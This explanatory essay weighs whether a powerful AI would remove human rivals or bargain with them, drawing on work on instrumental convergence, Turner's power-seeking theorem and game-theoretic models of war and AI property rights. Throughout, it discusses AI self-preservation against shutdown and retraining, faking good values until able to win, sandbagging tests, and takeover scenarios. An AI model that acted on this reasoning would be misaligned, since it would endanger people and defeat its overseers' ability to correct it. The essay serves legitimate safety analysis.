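OpenAI's experience suggests that the pressure to keep computers running can be strong. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the share of chips doing the affected kind of work on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers then moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The restrictions were meant to make Astra safer to work with, so this shift doesn't mean they failed. But limiting one model may do little to reduce the total number of copies.

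### How fast robots could multiply

Even billions of copies of an AI system would need people or machines to act for them in the physical world. The number of robots could also grow quickly, though factories cannot build robots as fast as computers can copy software.

A forecast reported by TechNode puts humanoid robot shipments at 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. The 2026 figure looks possible but hard to reach. Companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, including more than 16,000 in the third, according to DIGITIMES's *Global humanoid robot shipments exceed 16,000 in 3Q26* (2026), so they would need to ship up to 22,000 more in the fourth. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for 2026, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026), now looks too high. The bank also expects 1.2 million in 2030.

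Annual output of humanoids would grow from 60,000 to more than one billion in about nine years if it tripled every year, or in about fourteen if it doubled. The forecast in TechNode implies slower growth, about 1.7 times a year, and output would then take more than eighteen years to reach a billion. The table also shows when the humanoids built since the start of 2026, if none wore out, would outnumber the world's roughly 20 million active soldiers.

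| Growth in yearly output | Humanoids outnumber active soldiers | Output reaches about a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 2031 | 2035 |
| Doubles each year | 2034 | 2040 |
| Grows 1.7-fold each year | 2036 | 2045 |

Growth in 2026 has been faster than any of these rates. The research firm IDC found that shipments in the first half of the year were more than five times those of a year earlier, according to IT Home's *Nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half* (2026). But new industries often grow this fast from a small base, and few keep it up for a decade. IDC also found that most humanoids still go to research, performances, data collection and similar uses. These uses don't require a billion robots, so reaching that number would require robots that do ordinary work well.

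If they could, they might also build more robots. Suppose 1,000 robots, using the mines, power stations and factories they run, could double both their own number and those facilities every year. After ten years there would be about a million robots. If each doubling took six months, there would be about a billion.

Some researchers call such growth an industrial explosion. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates its speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity used by machinery makers. Human labour currently limits how fast these industries can expand together. By the essay's estimate, if AI and robots supplied that labour cheaply, physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

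The calculation is useful because it includes suppliers, since robots that assembled other robots from bought-in parts could multiply only as fast as people supplied the parts. But input-output tables describe an economy that is already running, and are less informative about how long it takes to open a mine or get a new chip factory working properly. The estimate also assumes that AI can replace human labour throughout the economy, so annual doubling could not begin before then.

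### What could stop the growth

Parts would probably run short first. The research firm Omdia, cited in United Daily News's *Humanoid robot shipments to rise to 2.6 million a year in 2035*, expects bottlenecks in image sensors, force sensors, cheap AI chips and power components. Each humanoid contains more than 50 chips, and one company, TSMC, makes most of the main processors for robots and similar devices. Omdia forecasts shipments of 2.6 million humanoids a year by 2035, which is less than 1% of what annual output would be by then if it tripled every year.

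Electricity would become a serious constraint later. A humanoid uses 500 to 1,000 watts, according to Omdia, so a billion of them working continuously would need roughly 15% to 30% of the electricity the world now generates, and each year's production would add to the demand. The total weight of material is less of a problem. At 60 kilograms each, a billion humanoids would weigh less than half as much as the roughly 90 million cars that factories make every year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with the physicist who made the input-output estimate, also finds that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier. Thermodynamics would still limit how fast any industry can grow.

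Governments could slow the growth through permits, taxes or limits on automated factories. The physicist's estimate of roughly annual doubling already allows for heavy regulation, and Forethought argues in its summary of his work that competition would make restraint unstable. A country that held back would risk falling behind in physical output, and therefore in military power. But governments would also have a strong interest in keeping control of the robots in their territory, particularly if they feared the AI systems that ran them.

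Robots, like drones, would add to an AI's strength only if it could take control of them. Copies of an AI could multiply within a year or two of becoming cheap, while robots would probably need a decade or more. For much of that time, an AI population as large as humanity's would still depend on people for most of its physical work.

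## The case that an AI would conclude it should remove every rival

An AI with enough copies and robots to win a war would still need a reason to start one. The usual argument that it would have a reason assumes only that the AI has a goal and that someone could get in its way.

### The argument in four premises

1. An AI will achieve more of its goal if it keeps operating.
2. Some other agent can stop it.
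3. The chance that this agent will stop it lowers how much of the goal the AI can expect to achieve.
4. The AI can remove the agent, and would gain more than it lost by doing so.

The conclusion is that the AI removes the agent. The premises don't depend on who the agent is, so the same reasoning would apply to every rival, including the AI's developer, governments and other companies' AIs.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips. It will make 100 million if nobody interferes and none if its operators shut it down today. A 10% chance of shutdown lowers its expected output to 90 million, so it has a reason to reduce the threat the operators pose.

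Premises 1 to 3 give the AI a reason to protect itself, but not a reason to eliminate everyone who might threaten it. It would gain just as much if the operators changed their minds, or if it moved somewhere they couldn't reach.

The argument relies on premise 4 to conclude that the AI should remove its rivals. Suppose killing the operators was certain to work but would disrupt production and reduce output by 5 million paperclips. The AI would end up with 95 million, more than it could expect if it did nothing. But if the attempt had a one-in-five chance of failing and getting the AI shut down, it could expect only 76 million and should leave the operators alone.

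The conclusion also requires that removal be better for the AI than every other response, not just that it produce a net gain. If the AI could win the operators' trust by giving up 1 million paperclips, and so reduce the chance of shutdown to 2%, it could expect about 97 million. That is more than it could expect from killing them, even if killing them were certain to work. Which response is best therefore depends on how much the AI would have to give up for each.

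Premise 3 measures help and harm by how much of its goal the AI can expect to achieve. This measure is a choice, and Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that such arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. The size of the goal also matters, because an AI with a small goal that it will almost certainly achieve has little to fear from anyone. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that even an AI that wanted just 32 paperclips could use endless resources to check repeatedly that it had made them. But he says this holds only if using the extra resources has no relevant downside for the AI, and a war would usually have one.

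### How the argument developed

The modern argument begins with *The basic AI drives* (2008), in which Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and so he was arguing for careful design. A drive to avoid harm would give an AI a reason to reduce threats, but not necessarily to remove every rival.

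Bostrom gave a reason for premise 1 that doesn't require an AI to value its own life. An AI whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then. He also argued that because software can copy itself, keeping its goals may matter more to an AI than keeping any particular copy running. Developers who wanted to retrain an AI would then be rivals too, because they would threaten its goals even if they never switched it off. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in Philosophical Studies, disputes this part of the argument, maintaining that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. If so, an AI might have no reason to resist retraining, though it could still have one to resist shutdown.

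Bostrom also argues that an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to eliminate potential threats if it could. In a footnote, he adds that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Such an AI would cooperate with people while that produced more digits, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more by destroying them. Bostrom does not show how often that condition would hold. He also admits that an AI unsure whether other superintelligences exist would face strategic problems that we don't fully understand. This is a large exception because other superintelligences would be the hardest rivals to remove.

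The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an AI might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. He thinks earlier writers worried too much about an AI carrying out its instructions in some disastrous way. Each side would be vulnerable to the other, which he says could lead to all-out war. He therefore warns that trying to keep an AI under control could bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

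This warning is partly right. The better people are at stopping an AI, the more it would gain by removing them. But strong controls also make an attack more likely to fail, which makes premise 4 less likely to be true. The warning therefore applies best to controls that threaten an AI without doing much to restrain it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI trying to preserve itself might first end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never disable it. It would eliminate them only "in the extreme case", to guarantee its safety. This order makes sense because an AI that killed its maintainers too early would run out of chips. But the guarantee may not be worth pursuing, since an AI that was already 99% safe could gain at most one more percentage point of safety by killing everyone.

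Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they argue that companies grow AI systems more than they engineer them, and do not understand how they work. If that is right, developers cannot count on an AI to care about people. An AI that didn't care would see human deaths as a loss only if people were useful to it, which makes premise 4 much easier to satisfy.

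### The threat of a second AI

If an AI were far more capable than people, premise 4 would be easy to satisfy, but premise 2 could fail because the AI might have little to fear from them.

Soares answers that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be just as capable and have different goals. People would therefore remain dangerous to the first one, however weak they were themselves. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post written before the book, he argues that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt to build a competitor, especially while they tried to evade the monitoring.

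This gives a powerful AI a reason to care what people do, but it is a better argument for disempowering them than for removing them. Building a competing AI takes a lot of electricity and many advanced chips, which few companies can make. An AI that controlled the chip factories and large data centres could prevent most attempts without watching eight billion people. It would have to keep that control indefinitely, and someone might hide a stock of chips or discover how to train a capable AI with far fewer. Even then, the competitor would start well behind an AI that already controlled most of the world's computers.

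A reader who replied to *But why would the AI kill us?* agreed that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. The reader also asked for numbers, starting with how many more resources an AI would get by killing people. Without that estimate, it is hard to say whether killing people would be worth it to an AI that already controlled them.

### What Turner's theorem proves

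Premise 1 is that an AI can achieve more by staying in operation. We can test a version of this mathematically in a world simple enough to describe completely. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, which list the states a world can be in, the actions available in each state and where those actions lead. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward.

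Their main example is a small tree, simplified here by leaving out one state. An agent starts at a fork with three paths. It can shut down permanently, go left, where there is one place to stay, or go right, where there are two. If it cares about its average reward over the long run, it should head for whichever of the four final places, counting shutdown, has the highest reward. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them.

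| First move | Places where the agent can stay | Arrangements in which this move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 6 of 24 |
| Go left | 1 | 6 of 24 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 of 24 |

Shutting down is best in only a quarter of the arrangements, even though the example doesn't give the agent a fear of death. Shutdown leads to only one of the four possible futures, and the agent probably ranks one of the other three highest.

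The general proof pairs arrangements of rewards. Whenever going left is best, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right produces an arrangement in which going right is best. Going right is therefore best in at least as many arrangements as going left. The second place on the right has no counterpart on the left, so there are additional arrangements in which going right is best, which gives it the larger total.

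Turner and colleagues define power similarly, as roughly the average value, over many possible goals, of the best future an agent can reach. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent gets 1/2 on average. An agent in the room on the right can choose the better of two such rewards, which averages 2/3, so it has more power.

The theorem is that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Here "most" means that if any reward function's rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Some arrangements may make shutdown the best outcome, but at least as many favour avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result, showing that at least three-quarters of the arrangements in the original tree favour avoiding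 shutdown. In a world with more places to go, the share could be much higher, and perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

The lists count every arrangement equally, but developers try to choose good reward functions, so "most" is not the probability that a real AI would avoid shutdown. It also doesn't mean "nearly all", because a quarter of goals in the simplified tree favour shutting down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) nonetheless describes an earlier result as showing that a randomly chosen goal will almost surely favour avoiding shutdown.

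Whether gaining power helps an agent also depends on how patient it is. An agent that cares only about its next step has no use for options it could exercise later. Even for patient agents, gaining power can be a waste of time. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

The theorem therefore supports something close to premise 1, but it is little evidence that an AI would remove its rivals, because the tree contains no other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They also state that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and that they haven't proved superintelligent AI would seek power.

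One of their examples even suggests a reason for restraint. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the robot's options. Destroying humanity would also be irreversible, so an AI that wanted to keep its options open might spare people unless they threatened more of its options than they provided.

### Whether an AI would pursue what is useful

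Power could be useful to an AI without the AI seeking it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes seeking some power from seeking so much that humanity permanently loses its own. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might want power in the same limited way.

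An AI might not have Thorstad's scruples. He accepts that training will probably give AI systems somewhat faulty goals, but points out that some faults are worse than others. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. An AI willing to destroy humanity would have to give human lives very little weight, or want something else so badly that it outweighed them.

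Thorstad doubts that training will produce faults this extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad described this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it rejected the plan on moral grounds. In experiments where an AI did learn the wrong goal, the results were much milder. One game-playing agent collected keys when it should have been opening chests.

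But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real power. As Bengio and colleagues point out, an AI weaker than humanity would have a reason to fake good values until it could win. Soares thinks that making an extremely capable AI care about people even a little is almost as hard as solving alignment completely, though his post doesn't defend this at length. If he is right, we can't assume that an AI will have scruples like Thorstad's. The disagreement is then about what training produces, which a general argument about useful goals can't settle.

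Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions about real AI from Turner's theorem. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an AI can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because no sensible AI would care which sheep it was counting, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what an AI will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

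The objection works against counting states, but premise 1 can be defended without counting them. An AI whose goal is to run a profitable company can't do so from inside Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains, so it has the same reason to stay out of Dreamland as to avoid shutdown. This reply depends on what the AI wants. It covers goals about the outside world, which are the kind that companies have most reason to give their AI systems, but it no longer covers nearly every possible goal.

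Thorstad also objects to the rearrangements. It isn't just luck that someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and not the other way around. There are also many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person more likely to harm her. Upbringing makes some values much more likely than others, and training could do the same for an AI.

However, training may leave many goals possible, because several goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), as summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), argue that an agent that learns any goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument answers Thorstad better than the original theorem does, because it starts from goals that training could produce. But it still concerns avoiding shutdown,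 which an AI might do without harming anyone.

### What random desires would lead an AI to do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow calculates what we should expect from an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, if we knew nothing about what it wanted. He gives every way the world could turn out a random score for how much Sia would like it. Each score is independent of the others, and no outcome is more likely than another to score well. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

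In a single decision between two acts with different expected results, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between destroying humanity and continuing to calculate pi. With more than two acts, some can be more likely than others, but none becomes very unlikely. Each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen if there are three acts, and at least a 12.5% chance if there are four.

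Gallow does find three biases in Sia's choices, toward acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. The bias against chance arises because an act with one certain result can score very high or very low, whereas an act with many possible results averages out near the middle. Sia picks the act with the highest score, so she more often picks one with a certain result.

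These biases are weak by definition, because Gallow counts an act as favoured if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked at random. This is a much weaker standard than Tarsney's "more likely than not". In one of Gallow's examples, the favoured act has a 38% chance of being chosen, and the other two have 33% and 29%. Even by this standard, he finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources.

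It is unclear whether the biases would make Sia more likely to remove her rivals. People are hard to predict, so a world without them might leave less to chance, but the war needed to remove them would be a gamble. Victory might give her more choices, or it might close off everything she could have done with people's help. The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger when an act gave Sia more choices but left more to chance.

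Comparing one act with another can hide a strong pattern, though. Suppose Sia could bring about 10 outcomes with the resources she has and another 990 if she first acquired more. If each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 99% chance that her favourite requires more resources. The bias towards having more choices that Gallow describes allows for this, and it could be large where resources open up enough possibilities. It would favour removing people only if they prevented Sia from getting most of the things she might want.

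Critics can also question whether the model should score each possible world independently. An agent that wants paperclips will be about equally happy with any two worlds that contain the same number of them. In Gallow's model, Sia is as likely to care strongly about whether she interrupted her calculations as about anything else, and such preferences can easily outweigh the usefulness of resources. If real goals ignore most details of the world, the usefulness of resources will matter more than his results suggest.

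Gallow responds by asking critics which probabilities they would use instead. This is fair, because once they describe the goals an AI is likely to have, they can no longer claim that it would seek resources or remove rivals regardless of its goals.

### Agents with many values

The paperclip-making AI has one goal that decides everything it does. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that such an agent could not be intelligent enough to cope with the real world. Evolution gave living things many values, which respond to different situations and often conflict. A hungry person eats freely, while a less hungry one remembers wanting to lose weight. When one value favours something extreme, others usually counteract it.

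Heylighen argues that language models absorb a similar mixture of values from human writing. If someone asked a model to design a system to maximise paperclip production, it would not suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make this seem plausible. He adds that language models have no drive of their own to survive and get their goals from their users.

Heylighen also thinks that no agent could eliminate every obstacle to its goal. To protect a paperclip factory, an AI would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every person alive. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would create a problem with rust. He argues that even a computer made from every particle in the universe could not work through all the combinations.

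But an AI doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice an obvious one, such as an operator who can switch it off. Generals plan wars without considering every combination of events. The argument is stronger against the idea of removing every rival, because an AI could never be sure it had found them all. The more rivals it expected to miss, the less safety it would gain by attacking the ones it knew about.

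The point about many values is harder to answer. An agent's other values will restrain it only if at least one of them weighs strongly enough against what it is about to do. People have many values and have still fought wars of extermination. They are also driving other species to extinction without intending to, as Bengio and colleagues note. Competition between companies could increase the danger by favouring AI systems that pursue goals more independently. Heylighen himself warns that forcing a language model to maximise a single measure would risk the kind of disaster he thinks today's models avoid.

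Even so, a modest second value can change the result. Cappelen and colleagues observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. The same could be true of an AI. In the paperclip example, killing the operators gained the AI 5 million paperclips compared with doing nothing, even when success was certain. It would let them live if it valued their lives at more than that.

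## The case that an AI would gain more from bargaining and trade

An AI that placed no value on human lives might still spare them, because fighting uses up resources. In the paperclip example, the AI did better by winning its operators' trust than by killing them. If deals like that are usually available, the argument for eliminating rivals usually fails.

### The bargaining model of war

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders fight wars that destroy things both sides want. If two sides know roughly how a war would end, they could agree to a similar division beforehand and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AI.

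Suppose the two sides dispute a pot of resources, such as the world's computers and electricity. If they fight, the winner takes everything that survives. When the AI's chance of winning is p and war destroys a share d of the pot, the AI can expect p(1 − d) of the original pot from a war, and humanity can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Each side should accept any peaceful share at least as large as what it expects from war.

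If the odds are even (p = 0.5) and war would destroy a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2), each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the pot, from fighting. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% to war. The width of this bargaining range always equals d, the share of the pot that war would destroy and a deal preserves.

| AI's chance of winning | Share war destroys | Least the AI would accept | Most humanity would give up |
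|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 99% |

Every row of the table has a possible deal, even when one side would almost certainly win. But the terms depend on strength, not fairness. Against an AI with a 90% chance of winning, people might have to settle for 8% of the pot, which could look a lot like disempowerment.

The current division of resources also matters, because AI systems own nothing. In this model, even an AI with a 10% chance of winning would rather fight than get nothing, so people would have to let it have at least 8% to avoid a war. They might not have to hand over any property if the AI already got that much of what it wanted by working for them.

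In the model, half the pot is worth half as much as all of it. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the economic theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) use a more general assumption that also allows each extra unit to be worth less than the last. When it is worth less, a guaranteed share becomes even more attractive compared with a gamble. But they note that some disputes, such as those over sacred places, may have no acceptable compromise. The same might be true of a dispute with an AI that cared only about making sure nobody could ever switch it off, since partial protection would be worth little to it.

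The model also assumes both sides would keep the deal, which is harder to ensure when one is growing stronger.

### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 80%, while people put theirs at 60%. At least one side must be too optimistic. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, the AI will demand at least 64% of the original total to avoid war, and people will demand at least 48%. Those demands add up to 112%, so no division can satisfy both.

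A smaller disagreement about who would win can still leave room for a deal. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot and each side put its own chance of winning at 60%, each would demand 48%, leaving 4% to spare. The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree and still reach a deal. If war would destroy half the pot, each side could be certain of winning and still settle for half.

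Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree more about their chances of winning a war than two human states would, partly because AI abilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Neither side would have an earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Much of the fighting might be over information and networks, and weapons that worked against one side might be useless against the other, since a virus that infects people can't infect a data centre. AI systems also develop their strategies through training, so even their developers may not know what they would do in an unfamiliar situation.

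These are good reasons to think the outcome would be hard to predict, but two sides can be equally unsure and still agree that the odds are even. Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons why their estimates might differ. Humans and AI may analyse the same data in different ways. Each side may bluff about its strength, and bluffs are harder to expose when nobody can measure that strength well. Many people also doubt that an AI could ever be more than an obedient tool, so they may be overconfident, and might not even realise there was anyone to bargain with.

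Overconfidence seems the most worrying of these, and the belief that humans must win because robots are few could be an example. If people were certain of victory, they would demand 80% of the pot. An AI that put its chance of winning at only 30% would demand 24%. The two demands add up to more than the whole pot, so there would be no deal. The belief could therefore cause a war even if people were more likely to win.

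Each side could try to avoid war by revealing its strength, but a weak AI would gain by pretending to be strong. Suppose people know that an AI is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of winning, and only the AI knows which. The strong AI would need 64% of the pot to accept peace, and the weak one only 16%. If people offered 64%, they would avoid war but keep just 36%, which is less than the 40% they could expect from fighting. If people offered 16%, the weak AI would accept, leaving them 84%, while the strong one would fight, leaving them 16% on average. The low offer is better for people because it would get them 50% on average, but it carries a 50% chance of war.

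This is a simple case of a general result that Baliga and Sjöström describe. When the sides have private information about their military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if they can sign a binding treaty and neither gains by striking first. Uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting is less dangerous, because if both know each side's odds of winning, they can divide the pot in proportion to their strength, and each will prefer its share to war.

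People can test AI systems far more thoroughly than any state can test a rival's army, and Goldstein recommends investing more in this testing. Its value depends on whether the tests can catch an AI that deliberately underperforms.

### Why AIs might want secure property rights

An AI that could earn money, as well as bargain for a share of what already exists, would have more to lose in a war. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their own goals openly. An AI that could do this would have less reason to deceive its developers or try to escape.

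Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that robbery has drawbacks even for those strong enough to get away with it. If a group of AIs seized everything people owned, each AI would have to worry that it might be next. It would also find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing if they feared losing what they earned. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he presents property rights as a way to reduce the risk of a violent robot revolution.

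*Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI ownership of the computing power it needs and of its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. These rights would protect it from other AIs as well as people.

The weakness of this argument is that AIs could agree to rob only humans. European settlers in North America and Australia took land from the people who lived there while keeping property fairly secure among themselves. AIs would find it at least as easy to tell humans from other AIs.

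A supporter could reply that AIs, unlike the settlers, should expect newer models to overtake them soon. An AI that will eventually be among the weak has a reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong rob them. This is a real difference, but it would protect people only if AIs couldn't agree on a rule that covered outdated AIs and left humans out. The argument also requires many AIs with separate interests. A single dominant AI, or a population of copies that all wanted the same thing, would have little reason to fear being robbed by newer models.

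It is also unclear who would pay to create AIs that own themselves. Assadi expects companies to need their AIs to hand over some of their wages voluntarily, to cover the cost of training and running them. He sees this as a benefit because it would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Depending on voluntary payments might equally lead companies to lobby against the rights.

### How contracts could change the outcome

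In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to work out which legal rights would make war less likely. They consider AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks include nonviolent acts, such as shutting down or retraining an AI, which companies can legally do whenever they like.

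| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **The AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

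One group of people could attack an AI without the rest of humanity agreeing to it. Suppose a company has an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals and replaces it with one that shares 80%. The company gets the benefit, while the risk that the old AI fights back falls on everyone.

Threatening the AI with punishment would do little, since an AI that already expects shutdown has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. People would have to give something up to respect that right, so an AI might not trust them to do so for long.

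This arrangement would also work only with certain payoffs. An AI that obeys people who exploit it must get more than 1,000, or it would do better to fight. Those people must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave it alone. A one-sided attack must therefore be worth more than 4,000 to satisfy both, so 5,000 would be enough but 3,999 would not.

One proposed solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it afterwards. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could then use for its own goals. Property rights would let it keep what it earned. The right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

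In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 an attack could yield. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got from any attack.

This result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade were worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 5,000, so peace would never become the better choice. That discount is about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% with one trade a week. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would discount the future much more steeply than that,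 so the rights would have to protect it from replacement too.

The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. A real AI might trade for years, keep its profits and then attack to take people's profits as well, so only the value of future trade would give it a reason to hold back.

Even with contracts, war remains a stable outcome. If either side expects an attack, it does better to attack as well and get 1,000 than to get nothing. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could help by showing each side what the other intends. They would grant AIs the rights before AIs become dangerous. People could still get the same work by force at that point, so giving up that option would be convincing evidence that people meant to cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*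 reaches a similar conclusion with a different game, in which peace can be stable only if the AI would do better by cooperating with people who trust it than by attacking them.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of studies on trade and war between countries found that about twice as many linked trade to peace as found the opposite. But these studies are all about humans, who need similar things and can rarely replace everyone on the other side, whereas an AI might be able to.

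### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade protects people only while they have something an AI wants to buy. They have plenty now, since they own nearly everything and run the mines, power stations and chip factories. But an AI would need to buy most resources only once, and robots may eventually do the work.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still find work if AIs became better at everything. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use more of its computing power to find primes.

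Unlike the lawyer, an AI isn't short of time, because it can copy itself. The number of copies would probably be limited by chips or energy. If chips were scarce, hiring people would make sense, because people don't need AI chips to live. If energy were scarce, people would compete with the AI for it, since they need it for food and heating. An AI that could do their work with less energy would have no reason to hire them. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

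They suggest that a powerful AI might escape this energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the main limit again. That is possible, but an AI with spare energy would also have reason to build more chips until it used up the energy.

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trading compared with not trading, but not that people would earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries became common, but there was no longer enough work to pay for feeding most of them. Comparative advantage also doesn't show that either side would gain more from trade than from robbery. The lawyer pays the accountant partly because she can't take over the accountant's office and rent it to someone else.

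### Whether a much stronger AI would take what it wanted

As an AI became stronger, it would be more likely to win a war and would probably lose less by fighting one. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of what was at stake, it would accept only deals that left people with 2% at most. If war destroyed nothing, the bargaining range would disappear and the AI would lose nothing by fighting.

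Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and it would have to win before people could destroy those things.

People could also make war more damaging to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which might hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. In the bargaining model, this increases d, the share of the pot that war would destroy. If an AI has a 95% chance of winning and d is 2%, it would accept no less than 93% of the pot. If d is 30%, it would accept as little as 67%, and people could bargain for up to a third. But the AI might disable the system before attacking, and people might set it off by mistake.

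The rights might help an AI become that powerful. It could spend its earnings on chips and political influence until it no longer needed to trade, and then attack with a much better chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to report how they used computing power, for example, and the law could forbid them to invest in weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs broad privacy and the freedom to copy themselves.

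Some experts worry that AI rights would outlaw off switches. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that a procedure for shutting down dangerous AIs could be at least as safe and practical with AI rights as without them.

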